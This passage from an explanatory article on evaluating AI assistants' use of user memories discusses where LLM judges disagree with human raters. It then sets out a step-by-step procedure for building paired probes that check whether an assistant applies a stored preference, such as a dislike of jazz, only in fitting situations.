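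Shared conventions are a reasonable standard for judging whether to apply a preference in a letter to a court or a bank, because the recipient's reaction matters as much as the user's taste. The user's own view should count most in choices such as what to eat or how to spend a weekend, and an outsider's label is only an estimate of that view.

An LLM judge is not a reliable substitute for people in this test. In the study of 87 users, GPT-5.2 preferred the reply with memories in 67% of the comparisons where users had a strong preference, while the users preferred it in 45%. In *PersEvalBench*, Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026) gave LLM judges replies that used a user's history properly, too little or too much. People recognised 94.4% of the replies that used it too little, while the best LLM judge recognised 63.9%. The LLM judges often noticed that something was wrong but named the opposite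 fault. Highlighting the relevant parts of the history barely helped.

A judge is more dependable with a narrower question. In BenchPreS, people decide beforehand whether a message should reflect a preference, and the judge decides only whether it does. On 300 messages, the judge agreed with human annotators 88.7% of the time.

### A procedure for paired probes

1. Give every probe a twin in which the assistant should leave the preference unused. Keep the preference and the request the same and change only the situation. For the user who dislikes jazz, the request might be "What should go on the itinerary for New Orleans?" In the first version, the user is travelling alone. In the second, the user is staying at home and planning the trip for their parents, who met at a jazz club. The situation should supply the facts without telling the assistant what to do with the preference.

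2. Choose a request for which a generic answer fails in one version and passes in the other. A New Orleans plan for the parents that leaves out jazz then suggests that the assistant has applied the user's own dislike.

3. Write separate pairs for change. In one version, an event or remark shows that the preference has lapsed, and in the other, a similar event leaves it intact. The user might join a friend's jazz band in the first and a friend's running club in the second. Include some changes that the user states outright, so that a failure to notice a change isn't confused with a failure to infer one.

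4. Have several people label both versions before they see any replies, and let them answer "either is fine". Keep the pairs they disagree on, but report them separately. If the history belongs to a real person, ask that person too.

5. Run both versions without the user's history. If the assistant already gets both right, the situation has given away the answer and the pair doesn't test memory.

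6. Use written replies for the main result, and have the judge answer two questions separately: whether the reply relies on the preference, and whether it suits the situation. Check a sample of its answers by hand for both versions.

7. Report how often the assistant used the preference when it applied and how often it did so when it didn't. Add the share of pairs in which both replies were right, because the two rates don't determine it. The selective assistant in the invented table could have got anywhere from 70 to 85 of its 100 pairs fully right.

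8. Repeat the test with an instruction to use preferences only where they fit, and report both rates again. If both fall by the same amount, the assistant has become more cautious but no better at judging when a preference applies.
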